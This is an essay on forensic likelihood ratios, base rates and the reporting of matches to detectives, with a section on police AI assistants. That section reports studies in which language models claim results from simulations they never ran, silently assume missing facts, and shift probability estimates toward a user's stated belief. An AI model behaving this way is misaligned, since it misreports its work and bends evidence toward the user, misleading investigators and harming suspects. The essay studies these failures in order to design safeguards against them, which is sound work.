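Researchers measure how much weight people give an LR by asking for their odds before and after they hear it, then dividing the later odds by the earlier odds. The result is the effective LR. If someone moves from odds of 1 to 2 to odds of 3 to 1, the effective LR is 6, even if the expert gave a different number.

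Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which researchers had shown LRs to people. Effective LRs were nearly always far too low. When the expert reported an LR of a million, the median effective LR was often below 10, whether the expert used numbers, words or match probabilities. People also seemed to sort LRs into two groups, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) reports an experiment in which people gave about the same answers for LRs of 5 and 55. Their answers were higher for 550, 5,500 and the largest value tested, but about the same across those three.

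This caution doesn't protect a suspect found by a search if the reader starts from an ordinary suspicion of 10%. A report that corrected only the reader's use of the LR would make matters worse. The correct figure for the plumber is 1%, but a reader who started at 10% and applied the full LR of 10,000 would reach 99.9%.

Some of the caution is also reasonable. In Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, 541 Americans read about a sexual assault in which DNA or a shoeprint matched the defendant. They also estimated the probabilities of a coincidental match (p), a laboratory error that produced a false match (e) and a frame-up (f). If the guilty person always matches, these imply

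LR = 1 / [f + (1 − f)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)e]

If the match probability is one in a million, the chance of a laboratory error is 1 in 1,000 and there is no chance of a frame-up, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000. A reader who gives this match a thousandth of the weight the expert stated has understood it correctly. When people answered by ticking a point on a scale of probabilities, they gave DNA roughly the weight implied by their own estimates of error, though they still gave shoeprints too little.

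But readers confuse the sources of error. Even though the expert had explained that the figures covered only coincidence, people thought a laboratory error was less likely when the match was rarer. The report should therefore state the error rate on its own line, or state that nobody has measured it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the case of Adam Scott, whom British police charged with a rape in Manchester in 2011 after a DNA match. He lived more than 300 kilometres away and spent five months in custody before an investigation found that the laboratory had contaminated the crime sample with his DNA, a mistake unrelated to how rare his profile was.

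#### How often people commit the prosecutor's fallacy

Thompson and Newman also asked people whether certain statements correctly interpreted the expert's testimony. One statement turned the likelihood ratio into odds on the source, saying that the defendant was 100 (or a million) times as likely as a random person to have left the DNA. Among people who heard a likelihood ratio, 91% accepted this statement, compared with 57% of those who heard a match probability and 18% of those who heard only words. On average, people rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7.

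The misleading statement differs from a correct LR by only a few words, so many people may have accepted it because it sounded familiar. The fallacy is much rarer when researchers look for it in people's own before-and-after estimates. Morrison and colleagues report rates of 2% to 9% in one study and 13% to 17% in another. Verbal statements don't reliably prevent the fallacy either. In a third study, 84% of people who had read a verbal statement failed to spot it, compared with 93% for LRs and 74% for match probabilities.

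Nearly half of Thompson and Newman's readers made the opposite mistake, agreeing that the match had little value because many other people could have left the trace. A report that gives a count of innocent matches should therefore also state how much the match raised the probability that the suspect left the trace.

Having the expert explain what a likelihood ratio (LR) means helps only a little. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert giving an LR of 30 or 3,000, with or without an explanation. They excluded people who started from even odds, because the prosecutor's fallacy gives the right answer in that case. Among the rest, 3% of those who heard the explanation updated correctly, compared with 0.7% of those who didn't, and 13% committed the fallacy, compared with 17%. The explanation's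 first worked example used even odds, which may have taught some people the fallacy, so an expert who gives an example should start from a low prior.

### Counting people

Counts of people make the base rate easier to use. In an experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), 60 students worked through 15 problems like the disease test described earlier. When the problems gave probabilities, the students reasoned correctly 16% to 28% of the time, depending on the wording. When the problems gave natural frequencies, which are counts from a single imagined population, they reasoned correctly 46% to 50% of the time. For example, 8 of 10 sick people test positive, and so do 95 of 990 healthy people. These counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to add 8 and 95 to see that 8 of the 103 people who test positive are sick.

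Later studies found the same advantage for natural frequencies but worse performance overall. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* reports that in McDowell and Jacobs's (2017) meta-analysis of these studies, only 24% of answers were correct even with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities.

A newer trial compared counts with LRs directly. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students the same problem about a virus test in both forms. In the LR version, the odds of infection were 10 to 990, and a positive result made them eight times higher. For one positive test, 36% answered correctly with counts and 22% with LRs. For two positive tests in a row, LRs did better, with 11% correct compared with 5% for counts.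 To include the second test, students had to convert some counts back into percentages in the count version, but only had to multiply by eight again in the LR version.

A report on a single match should use counts and add the likelihood ratio for the analyst who will later combine it with a phone record or an alibi. It should also include the worked arithmetic, because most of these students could not do it in either form, and jurors and detectives are unlikely to do much better.

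#### Counts for a score

With DNA, the expected number of innocent matches is the number of people in the pool expected to share the profile by chance. A face score needs more care, because it is easy to make the mistake of counting the innocent people who would score at least as high.

In the earlier example, a score of 0.60 had an LR of 100,000. Suppose that only three of the 10 million different-person pairs scored 0.60 or more. An analyst could truthfully write that fewer than one innocent person in a pool of a million would score this high. Readers would conclude that the police probably had the right man, but the chance of that was 9% even before allowing for the search. The statement leaves out that the right man would usually score much higher than 0.60.

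The fair comparison is with scores close to 0.60. The offender has a 4% chance of such a score, and on average 0.4 innocent people in a pool of a million would have one. That makes ten innocent matches for every true one, which is the size of the pool divided by the LR. If the police have ruled out 100,000 people in the pool, the ratio falls to nine to one.

#### Error rates instead of an LR

Ribeiro and colleagues tested another format that uses counts. They told 738 people about a fingerprint match and gave each person either an LR or the results of tests on fingerprint examiners, such as 99 correct answers on 100 matching pairs and 99 on 100 non-matching pairs. People's judgements varied more with the test results than with the LR. In a second experiment, 499 people saw both and tended to discount the LR.

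The comparison somewhat favoured the test results, which ranged from 50% correct, no better than tossing a coin, to 99% correct, equivalent to an LR of 99. All but the two lowest LRs in the other group were above 99. People may find it easier to tell useless evidence from good evidence than to tell strong evidence from stronger evidence. Still, test results show how often the method goes wrong, and a report on a face match should include them if the tests used similar images.

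Format may matter less than these experiments suggest. According to *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, Bali and Martire (2025) gave people an entire expert report instead of a short extract and found that the way it expressed the conclusion made no significant difference. Morrison and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows the best way to present an LR, and they recommend further research on numbers, with words only as an addition.

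### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

Intelligence analysts use a different scale, which describes the conclusion rather than the evidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for intelligence analysis, defines "almost no chance" as 1% to 5%, "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, "unlikely" as 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" as 45% to 55%, "likely" as 55% to 80%, "very likely" as 80% to 95% and "almost certain" as 95% to 99%.

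The candidate in the face search has an LR of 100,000, which counts as "very strong support" on ENFSI's scale, and a 10% chance of being the person in the image, which is "very unlikely" under the intelligence standard. Both phrases are correct, but a detective who reads only the first may arrest him, and one who reads only the second may drop a lead that is well worth an hour's checking.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how well supported the judgement is, including the quality of its sources. Analysts must not put the two in the same sentence, because a hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could remember only the word "high".

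In a suspect search, the likelihood that the matched person is the offender might be 10%, and confidence in that figure might be low because the size of the pool is a guess and no one has tested the software on dark footage. The phrase "high-confidence match" doesn't separate likelihood from confidence. It could mean that the person is probably the offender, that the image was sharp, or only that the score passed a threshold.

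### Who should supply the prior

Most forensic statisticians want the expert to give only the LR. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* sets out the usual division of labour, in which the expert supplies the LR and the decision-maker supplies the prior odds. A laboratory analyst hasn't heard the alibi or the witnesses, and shouldn't decide how suspicious the defendant was before the test. If the analyst includes such evidence in a posterior, the jury may count it again.

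This works well for the business partner, about whom detectives already knew a good deal, but badly for the plumber. His prior depends on how many people could have left the blood and how many records the police searched, and a reader given only the LR knows neither. That reader is likely to assume the police had some other reason to look at him, when the match was the only one.

An analyst can give the missing information without choosing a prior for anyone. The sentence "If a million people could have left the trace, the chance is 10%" only states arithmetic, so the reader can still reject the million. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests a similar table that lists several prior odds and the posterior odds each would produce, and adds that the table helps readers see the difference between an LR and a posterior.

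The evidence for such tables is discouraging so far. Morrison and colleagues describe two studies by Nance and Morris that gave people a chart of priors and posteriors. With an LR of 25, the median effective LR was 4.5 to 9.0 without the chart and 4.1 to 5.4 with it. With a much larger LR, it was 7.0 with or without the chart. But such a chart might list priors from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, with nothing between 0% and 5%, where nearly every suspect found by a search starts. Readers also need to know their prior to use the chart. To use a table of pools, they need to know how many people could have committed the crime, which a detective can at least investigate.

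The reporter should state the likelihood ratio as the finding, then show the posterior for a few named suspect pools. At a trial, a judge may have good reasons to exclude the posteriors. But during an investigation, no judge or jury supplies a prior, and a detective who receives only the likelihood ratio will probably use a bad one.

### Whether an expert's LR can serve another person

In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017), two statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object to having jurors multiply their own prior odds by somebody else's LR. They argue that Bayes' rule only tells a person how to combine their own prior odds with their own LR.

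The two LRs can differ because an LR contains prior judgements of its own. If several other people could have left the trace, its denominator is an average over them:

LR = P(E | the suspect left it) / [sum of w_j P(E | person j left it)]

Here w_j is the probability that person j left the trace if the suspect didn't. Suppose the plumber has a brother with a 1 in 50 chance of sharing his profile, while an unrelated person has a 1 in 10,000 chance. An expert who considers only unrelated people reports an LR of 10,000. A detective who knows that the brother has burgled houses on the same street might think there is a 5% chance that the brother left the blood if the plumber didn't. The detective's LR is then about 900, and both LRs are calculated correctly.

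Mackor and Prakken (2025) similarly argue that when an expert compares only two of several possible explanations, the court can't conclude anything about their posterior probabilities from the LR, and the expert has to make that very clear. In the plumber's case, the expert could name "an unrelated person" as the alternative and give a separate LR for the brother.

Lund and Iyer want experts to show how far a likelihood ratio (LR) depends on the expert's choices, but they don't want to ban LRs. An expert would begin with a narrow set of assumptions and calculate the range of LRs it allows, then relax the assumptions step by step and report each wider range. Lund and Iyer call the sets of assumptions a lattice and the widening ranges an uncertainty pyramid.

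In the face example, chance variation in the four different-person pairs near 0.60 gave an LR range of roughly 50,000 to 200,000. The range grows to about 24,000 to 520,000 if the analyst also allows for the average differences between ancestry groups that Geradts found. For a pool of a million, the candidate's probability is then between 3% and 37%. If the test images were much sharper than the footage, there may be no defensible range. Lund and Iyer (2016), in an earlier version of the paper, suggested that in such cases the expert should describe the tests and their outcomes and leave out the LR.

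Simone Gittelson and colleagues (2018) replied in *Forensic Science International* that Lund and Iyer were attacking a practice nobody recommends, since everyone agrees that a court should not accept an expert's LR without examining it. Lawyers regularly question experts about the basis of their figures. Gittelson and colleagues still consider the LR the most informative summary, provided the expert explains how they arrived at it. Some Bayesians also reject reporting a range. They hold that an LR already includes all the expert's uncertainty, so putting an interval around it counts that uncertainty twice.

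That last argument is sound for an expert making a personal decision, who needs one number to act on. But a reader also needs to know whether another month of testing or a different expert would change the number much. Cross-examination can bring this out at trial, as Gittelson and colleagues say, but nobody cross-examines the analyst before a detective applies for a warrant, so the report has to give the range.

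### A model report

Here is a report on a hypothetical face match with the same LR. It assumes that each of the three pools includes all 100,000 men in the gallery.

> We compared a still from the shop's camera with booking photographs of 100,000 local men. Photograph 2207 scored highest, and we treated the other men as ruled out. The score is about 100,000 times more probable if the still shows the man in photograph 2207 than if it shows an unrelated man, and our test data support a range of 50,000 to 200,000. In a pool of a million men, we would expect about nine false matches like this for every true one. Before any other evidence, the chance that the man in photograph 2207 is the man in the still is 33% if the pool is 300,000 men (range 20% to 50%), 10% if it is 1 million (5% to 18%), and 3% if it is 3 million (2% to 6%). We have not checked where he was at the time, whether he has a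 brother, or how his other photographs score. We have not assessed whether the man in the still committed the theft.

The bad version is much shorter:

> 93% match, strong lead.

The 93% is the software's similarity score, which the model report leaves out because readers would take it for a probability. On ENFSI's scale, "strong" would describe an LR of 1,000 to 10,000, which gives someone from a pool of a million at most a 1% chance of being the person sought, but a judge will probably take the word to mean that the police have found him. The four words would not prompt a reader to ask how many photographs the software searched or whether anyone had checked where the suspect was.

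With the model report, a detective can often decide what to do without knowing the size of the pool. Under the harms assumed earlier, checking a man's work records was worthwhile at a probability above 2%, and arresting him required a probability above 50%. The central figures for all three pools fall between these thresholds, so the detective should check his work records but not arrest him yet.

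## What AI assistants do with base rates, and how to build one that reports them

Police have begun to use AI analytic assistants, language-model systems that search, summarise or rank investigative data for a human reader. To report a match properly, an assistant has to compute a posterior from the numbers it is given, detect when the base rate is missing, and keep its estimate steady when the detective has settled on a suspect. The best current models are very good at the arithmetic but less dependable at the other two tasks.

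### What police assistants report today

Longeye, a San Francisco company, sells an assistant that turns uploaded phone data, jail calls, documents and video into timelines, maps and spreadsheets. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) reported in January that 12 agencies were testing it. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* later reported 35. An Oklahoma City detective who used to spend about 20 hours a week monitoring murder suspects' jail calls now spends less than five. A colleague used the software to translate ten calls and found a confession. This work needs no likelihood ratio, because anyone can listen to the call.

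Cellebrite, which makes software for extracting data from phones, released an assistant called Genesis to all its customers in June 2026. In its brochure, *Genesis* (2026), Cellebrite promises that the assistant will trace each finding to its source "with confidence indicators". It isn't clear what these indicators measure, and a detective could easily mistake one for the probability that a suspect is guilty. Police in Anchorage use another assistant, Closure, to brief new detectives on cold cases. Closure's chief executive told Axios that it finds material for humans to verify (*AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases*, 2026).

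None of these makers appears to say publicly that its assistant reports an LR, a pool or an error rate. They offer citations, which help a detective catch an invented fact but don't show how much weight a real one carries. Longeye uses only what the police upload, and Cellebrite says that Genesis grounds its answers only in the evidence provided. This restriction is a sensible guard against made-up facts, but it can also exclude the base rate, because case files seldom include the number of people who could have committed the crime.

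A case in San Mateo County, California, shows what is missing. Police suspected the same people of two robberies, committed a few days and about an hour's drive apart, and obtained roughly 300,000 phone mast records. Longeye found seven devices that appeared at both places. Four belonged to telemarketing companies, and the other three had communicated only with one another. Government Technology reports that Longeye's founder, Guillaume Delépine, thinks this helps build a pretty strong case.

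He may be right, but the overlap alone doesn't show it. Suppose each search covered 2,000 phones in a region with three million. If people visited the two areas independently, about one innocent phone would appear in both searches. Three phones that travel together count as a single coincidence, since they could belong to a family or a work crew. Most of the weight of the evidence therefore comes from the fact that they contacted nobody else, and someone would have to measure how common such groups are.

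British police are considering tasks that come closer to weighing evidence. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 jobs that language models could do for police in England and Wales within five years, along with 17 risks. One job is to find passages in different witness statements that corroborate each other. An assistant that did the same with the two warrants for Randal Reid would have found that they agreed, although both came from one face search. Calder and colleagues also warn that a model could add content to a witness statement and make a weak case look strong enough to charge.

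The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools*, a planned British study, will compare the functions and costs of such assistants and look for effects on productivity and investigations. It could usefully also count how often the assistants' leads are wrong.

### Computing a posterior from given numbers

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented problem in which an unknown protein belonged to one of eight classes. Each model received the prior probability of every class and the information needed to calculate the probability of each test result for each class. It then chose six tests, one at a time, and updated its probabilities after each result.

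Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models did badly. By the end, the probability they gave the true class was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than a perfect Bayesian's. The newer models often picked the most likely class correctly but gave it a probability that was much too high or too low. Three of the models could reason before answering, and this brought their probabilities close to the exact ones. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

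A harder version of the problem had no exact formula and needed a simulation. Models recognised this, but some then reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answers.

Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for probabilities that had to be consistent with each other. For example, a film can't be more likely to score above 95% than above 90%. When they asked in separate conversations, most sets of answers were inconsistent. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent answers in 10% of cases. So if two detectives ask about two suspects in separate chats, the probabilities may add up to more than 100% even though only one person committed the crime.

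An assistant can also get the probability right and still give bad advice. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure the two kinds of error separately. Let L(a) be the expected harm of an action a, calculated with the correct probability. Let a* be the best action, â the one the model chooses, and b the one that would be best if the model's stated probability were correct. Then

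L(â) − L(a*) = [L(b) − L(a*)] + [L(â) − L(b)]

The left side is the avoidable harm. On the right, the first bracket is the part of that harm caused by a wrong probability, and the second is the part caused by not acting on the stated probability.

With the harms assumed earlier, searching the home of someone with a 10% chance of guilt has an expected harm of 27, compared with 6 for not searching. A model that recommends the search therefore adds 21 units of avoidable expected harm. The error is in the probability if the model estimated the chance at 40%, and in the choice if it correctly estimated 10%.

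With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors in their probabilities or decisions on the simplest problems. As the evidence became more complicated, they made errors, mainly in the probabilities. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time, even when Sun and colleagues gave it the probability. Training a model to improve either its probabilities or its decisions did not reliably improve the other. An assistant that estimates the chance of guilt well may therefore still judge poorly whether to make an arrest.

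These tests supplied the numbers or the data behind them. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) had the models supply their own numbers, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now outdated. Each model was told that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. It estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had performed surgery. In 420 sessions with each model, both used the base rate roughly as Bayes' rule requires, about as well as people had in an earlier study.

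In at least 99% of the sessions, the models gave exactly 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, which would turn even a prior of one in a million into certainty. An assistant would make the same mistake if it assumed that innocent people never look this much like the offender.

Both models also condemned an imaginary person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had themselves just used base rates for men and women. That seems a little harsh, because if nurses never perform surgery, both people must be doctors, and the claim was wrong by the models' own figures.

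None of these experiments used priors as low as those in a suspect search. The correct probabilities in the test by Sun and colleagues went no lower than 2%. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, has an example that shows why low priors matter. One machine makes 60% of a factory's items, 5% of them defective, and another makes 40%, 3% of them defective. Asked for the chance that a defective item came from the first machine, a small model ignored the production shares and answered 5/8 instead of 5/7, an easy error to miss. If the first machine made only 1% of the items, the same method would still give 62.5%, but the correct answer would be 1.7%. The model had checked its work by confirming that its probabilities added up to one, but they would have done so with or without the base rate.

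Telling a model to avoid base-rate neglect may not help. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on a set of judgement biases that included base-rate errors. Instructions meant to reduce these biases slightly reduced accuracy, although similar instructions greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose whichever option came first.

### Noticing that the base rate is missing

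Models seem to be much better at noticing missing information when someone asks them to look for it. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models had to say how many facts a logic problem was missing. They wrongly called an incomplete problem complete only 0.6% of the time, but they often misjudged how many facts were missing and had trouble working out which ones they needed.

When nobody asks about the pool, a model may assume one. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models given incomplete requests silently assumed the missing facts 41.1% of the time. It also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they should. Training that improves a model's arithmetic could therefore make it more likely to invent a pool. These studies tested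 earlier models, and newer ones may do better.

It also matters whether the missing fact could change the conclusion. *When to Stop Asking* (2026), a study of medical questions, points out that few experiments test whether models can tell. If a DNA profile has a match probability of one in a trillion, increasing the pool from one million people to three million makes little difference to the source probability. With an LR of 100,000 from a face search, the same change can turn a lead that is worth an hour's checking into one that is barely worth it. None of these experiments gave a model a match and left out the pool, so we have no measurement of how often an assistant would ask for it.

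### When the detective has already settled on a suspect

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence justifies. It can be hard to tell from reasonable updating, because a detective's opinion may reflect something the model doesn't know. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate the two. They asked models for probabilities, such as the chance that a negotiation would end a certain way. They then asked again, adding that either the user or a named third person believed in the outcome. A model that treated the opinion purely as evidence should have given it about the same weight in both cases.

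The user's opinion moved all six models in the table further than the third person's did. Atwell and colleagues report each shift as a change in the natural log of the odds, so a shift of x has the same effect as evidence with an LR of e^x. The last column applies each model's average shift to a suspect with a 10% chance of guilt, a case the experiment did not test.

| Model | Average shift after the user's opinion | Equivalent LR | A 10% chance becomes |
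|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 11% |
| Phi-4 | 0.29 | 1.3 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.55 | 1.7 | 16% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.64 | 1.9 | 17% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.16 | 3.2 | 26% |

Most of these models are small or old. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on much stronger models. They asked for the probability of events such as a crewed Mars landing by 2040, with and without a line in which a user claiming to work in the field expressed belief or doubt. They measured each shift as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction, so a move from 10% to 19% counts as a tenth because it covers 9 of the 90 points above 10%.

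Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and a Gemini model moved their estimates 1% to 7% of the way towards a believer's view, and 22% to 34% of the way towards a sceptic's. A DeepSeek model moved about halfway towards either. If the first three behaved the same way in a suspect search, a convinced detective would raise their estimate from 10% to between 11% and 16%. These figures may overstate the problem, because Phan and colleagues chose questions on which models had already shifted in earlier tests.

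Making a model less likely to change its answers would also do harm. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, challenged models' answers to factual questions. Half of the challenges pushed a correct answer towards a wrong one, and half did the reverse. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%, so the model that was less swayed by users was also less responsive to good evidence. Instructions to be less sycophantic reduced both kinds of updating. A detective who gave an assistant such an instruction might also make it less likely to take account of an alibi.

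Shapira and colleagues also found that an answer from a lookup tool swayed models more than the user's own belief did. A face search is such a tool, so an assistant that resisted a detective's belief well could still give far too much weight to a "93% match" from the software.

The case file can bias a model in the same direction even if the detective says nothing. According to *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), models that predict verdicts lean towards guilt because the written accounts they read already presume it. The paper proposes adding a second model that acts as a defence lawyer and disputes those assumptions.

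### A design that keeps the weighing out of the model's hands

These results suggest letting the language model find the inputs and ask for missing ones, while ordinary code does the calculation. The model can write the text around the figures but can't alter them. An assistant built this way would handle a match in seven steps:

1. Record how the person came under suspicion, including which data the police searched, how many people it covered and how many candidates it returned.
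2. Require a proposition and a pool. "He is the man on the footage" and "he committed the theft" are different propositions and may need different pools.
3. Take the LR from a system that someone has validated on material like that in the case, and record its version and test data. If there is no such system, leave the LR blank. The model never fills it in from its own impression of the evidence.
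4. Compute the posterior in code, and show the formula and inputs. As a check, the code repeats the calculation with a pool 1,000 times larger. If the odds don't fall about a thousandfold, the calculation has left out the base rate.
5. Record what each piece of evidence came from, and flag any that share an origin. The code multiplies their LRs only if someone supplies an LR for the later evidence that takes the earlier evidence into account.
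6. Give a range when an input is uncertain or missing. If the LR itself is missing, report how large it would have to be for the person to have a 50% chance.
7. Refuse to convert a similarity score into a probability, even if the software displays it as a percentage.

The model should also read the case file in a separate session that doesn't include the detective's message, so that the detective's belief can't affect the result. The form has no field for how sure the detective is, but if that certainty rests on a fact, such as a tattoo the detective remembers from an earlier arrest, the detective can enter the fact as evidence.

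### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone stole laptops from a college office, and a corridor camera recorded a man leaving with a bag. A detective tells the assistant that a face search gave a 91% match with a man named Hale, that the receptionist picked him from a line-up, and that it is definitely him. The detective asks the assistant to write a paragraph for the warrant application that says how likely it is that Hale did it.

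In its separate session, the model finds the search log. The software compared the footage with 60,000 booking photographs of local men and returned 20 candidates, with Hale at the top. The line-up form shows that police included Hale because of that search. The file also shows that someone used Hale's travel card at a station 12 miles away 20 minutes before the theft, which the detective didn't mention.

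The assistant states the proposition as "Hale is the man on the footage". Whether that man stole the laptops is a separate question, since he might have been a student with a bag. The file doesn't give a pool, so the assistant asks for one. The detective says only that the man could be from anywhere in the area, so the assistant proposes three pools, for the men in the town, the county and the wider region. The detective accepts them.

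The police laboratory has tested this version of the software on similar footage. Its tests give Hale's score an LR of 40,000, with a range of 20,000 to 80,000. The LRs of everyone else in the gallery add up to 20,000. If every man in the pool is equally likely beforehand, and the pool includes everyone in the gallery, the formula for a ranked list becomes

P(Hale is the man on the footage) = LR / (N − n + S)

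Here N is the size of the pool, n is the 60,000 men in the gallery, and S is the sum of all the LRs in the gallery, including Hale's. The code returns these results:

| Pool | LR of 20,000 | LR of 40,000 | LR of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 men | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 600,000 men | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| 2,000,000 men | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The code omits the line-up because nobody has measured how often a witness picks an innocent look-alike chosen by software. With the invented LR of 1.25 from the earlier line-up example, the 7% would rise only to 8%. The travel card could matter more, but its weight depends on who used it and whether Hale could have reached the college in 20 minutes. The assistant lists these questions as things to check and doesn't guess an LR.

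Its draft follows the same principles as the model report on a face match:

> A search of 60,000 photographs returned Hale as the closest match to the man on the footage. If 600,000 men could be that man, the chance that he is Hale is about 7%. This chance ranges from 1% to 33% across the pools and test results we considered. The receptionist also picked Hale from a line-up, but we have not counted this because the police included him for his resemblance to the man. Someone used Hale's travel card 12 miles away 20 minutes before the theft, and we have not established who. We have not assessed whether the man on the footage took the laptops.

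If the detective asks the assistant to call it a strong match and leave out the rest, the model can shorten the wording, but the code keeps the probability and the pool together in the draft. If the laboratory had never tested the software on such footage, the assistant could not give a probability. It could still report that, with a pool of 600,000, the LR would have to be at least 540,000 for Hale to have an even chance of being the man.

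### False precision, invented priors and ignored caveats

A figure like 7% can look more exact than it is, because one of its inputs is a guess about how far the thief might have travelled. Rounding the figure and giving the range both help. Without the number, a judge who reads "strong match" will still guess how likely it is that Hale is the man, probably without considering the pool.

A related objection is that the assistant should not supply priors. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* says it is outdated to advise experts to report directly on the defendant's guilt. For a trial, the assistant could export only the LR and its proposition. In an investigation, the detective has to choose a pool, and with this assistant does so openly. A detective who wants a higher figure could insist on the smallest pool. Showing all three pools makes that harder, and a log of who changed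 an input would help a supervisor or defence lawyer to spot it. Genesis already records every query with the user's identity and the time.

The worry about ignored caveats is harder to answer. The experiments on charts of priors and posteriors suggest that readers may get little from a table like Hale's. Putting the pool in the same sentence as the probability at least makes it harder to quote one without the other, and the assistant can withhold a draft until someone fills in the pool. But an officer can still retype the paragraph and leave the pool out. Axon, whose Draft One software drafts police reports from body-camera audio, says that each officer remains the report's author and approves every word. That makes the officer responsible for the text but doesn't ensure that the caveats stay in.

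Filbry and colleagues raise a different objection, that rigid frameworks for updating beliefs may no longer be necessary. They found that modern reasoning models can do about as well without one. This is probably true for problems that supply all the probabilities, but a suspect search usually doesn't, and the seven steps are mostly about where the inputs come from. Filbry and colleagues also recommend keeping an explicit record of the current probabilities, so that people can inspect them and they stay consistent between conversations.

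That record would be of little use to a defendant who never learned of it. Utah and California require police to disclose when generative AI helped write a report, but according to The Indiana Lawyer, an assistant like Longeye may fall outside these laws because it doesn't currently write patrol reports. The Oklahoma City detective who uses it thinks it counts as "work product" and probably wouldn't have to be disclosed. If so, Hale's lawyer might see the warrant application but not the log showing that the detective asked the assistant to leave out the pool.

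## Testing whether the reports are calibrated

The assistant put the chance that Hale is the man on the footage at 7%. That figure could be right whether or not he turns out to be that man. But if an assistant gives several hundred people a 7% chance each, about 7 in every 100 should turn out to be the person the police wanted. If far fewer do, the fault could lie in the likelihood ratios, the search or the assistant, so each needs its own test. Detectives can also misread a correct figure, so a police force has to test whether they understand the reports.

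### The likelihood ratios

To test its LRs, a laboratory runs its system on pairs whose answers it knows. Some pairs come from the same source, such as two photographs of one person, and the others come from different sources. The usual measure of error is Cllr, the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

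Every pair adds a penalty, which increases as the LR falls for same-source pairs and as it rises for different-source pairs. Suppose a system gives two same-source pairs LRs of 100 and 10, and two different-source pairs LRs of 0.1 and 2. The penalties for the same-source pairs are 0.014 and 0.138, which average 0.076. Those for the different-source pairs are 0.138 and 1.585, which average 0.861. The mean of these two averages is 0.47.

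If the system had given the last pair an LR of 1,000 instead of 2, that pair's penalty would be 9.97 and the Cllr would be about 2.6. A system that always gives an LR of 1 has a Cllr of 1, which is better, so the police would be better off with no LR at all.

A Tippett plot shows where such errors occur. For each LR on the horizontal axis, one curve shows the share of same-source pairs with a higher LR, and another shows the same for different-source pairs. In a calibrated system, at most one different-source pair in 1,000 can have an LR of 1,000 or more, because LRs that high must be at least 1,000 times as common among same-source pairs. If the plot shows 1% of different-source pairs above 1,000, the system is overstating its evidence at least tenfold.

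#### Two kinds of loss

A high Cllr can mean that the system can't distinguish the two kinds of pairs, or that it can but gives them the wrong LRs. To find out which, the analyst sorts the pairs by LR and replaces the LRs with the best-fitting values that keep the same order. In the example with the LR of 1,000, the pairs from lowest to highest are different-source, same-source, same-source and different-source. The different-source pair at the top is out of place, so the method gives the top three pairs a single LR. That group contains all the same-source pairs and half the different-source ones, so its LR is 100% divided by 50%, or 2. The remaining pair gets an LR of 0.

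With these corrected values, Cllr falls from 2.6 to 0.69. The remaining 0.69 is the discrimination loss, which a laboratory cannot remove by assigning new LRs in the same order. The other 1.9 is the calibration loss, which a laboratory can reduce by improving how it converts scores to LRs.

*An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated and partly automated LR systems. In one study of Italian signatures, the system had a Cllr of 0.655 but a discrimination loss of only 0.021. It separated genuine signatures from forgeries almost perfectly, and nearly all the error came from poorly calibrated LRs.

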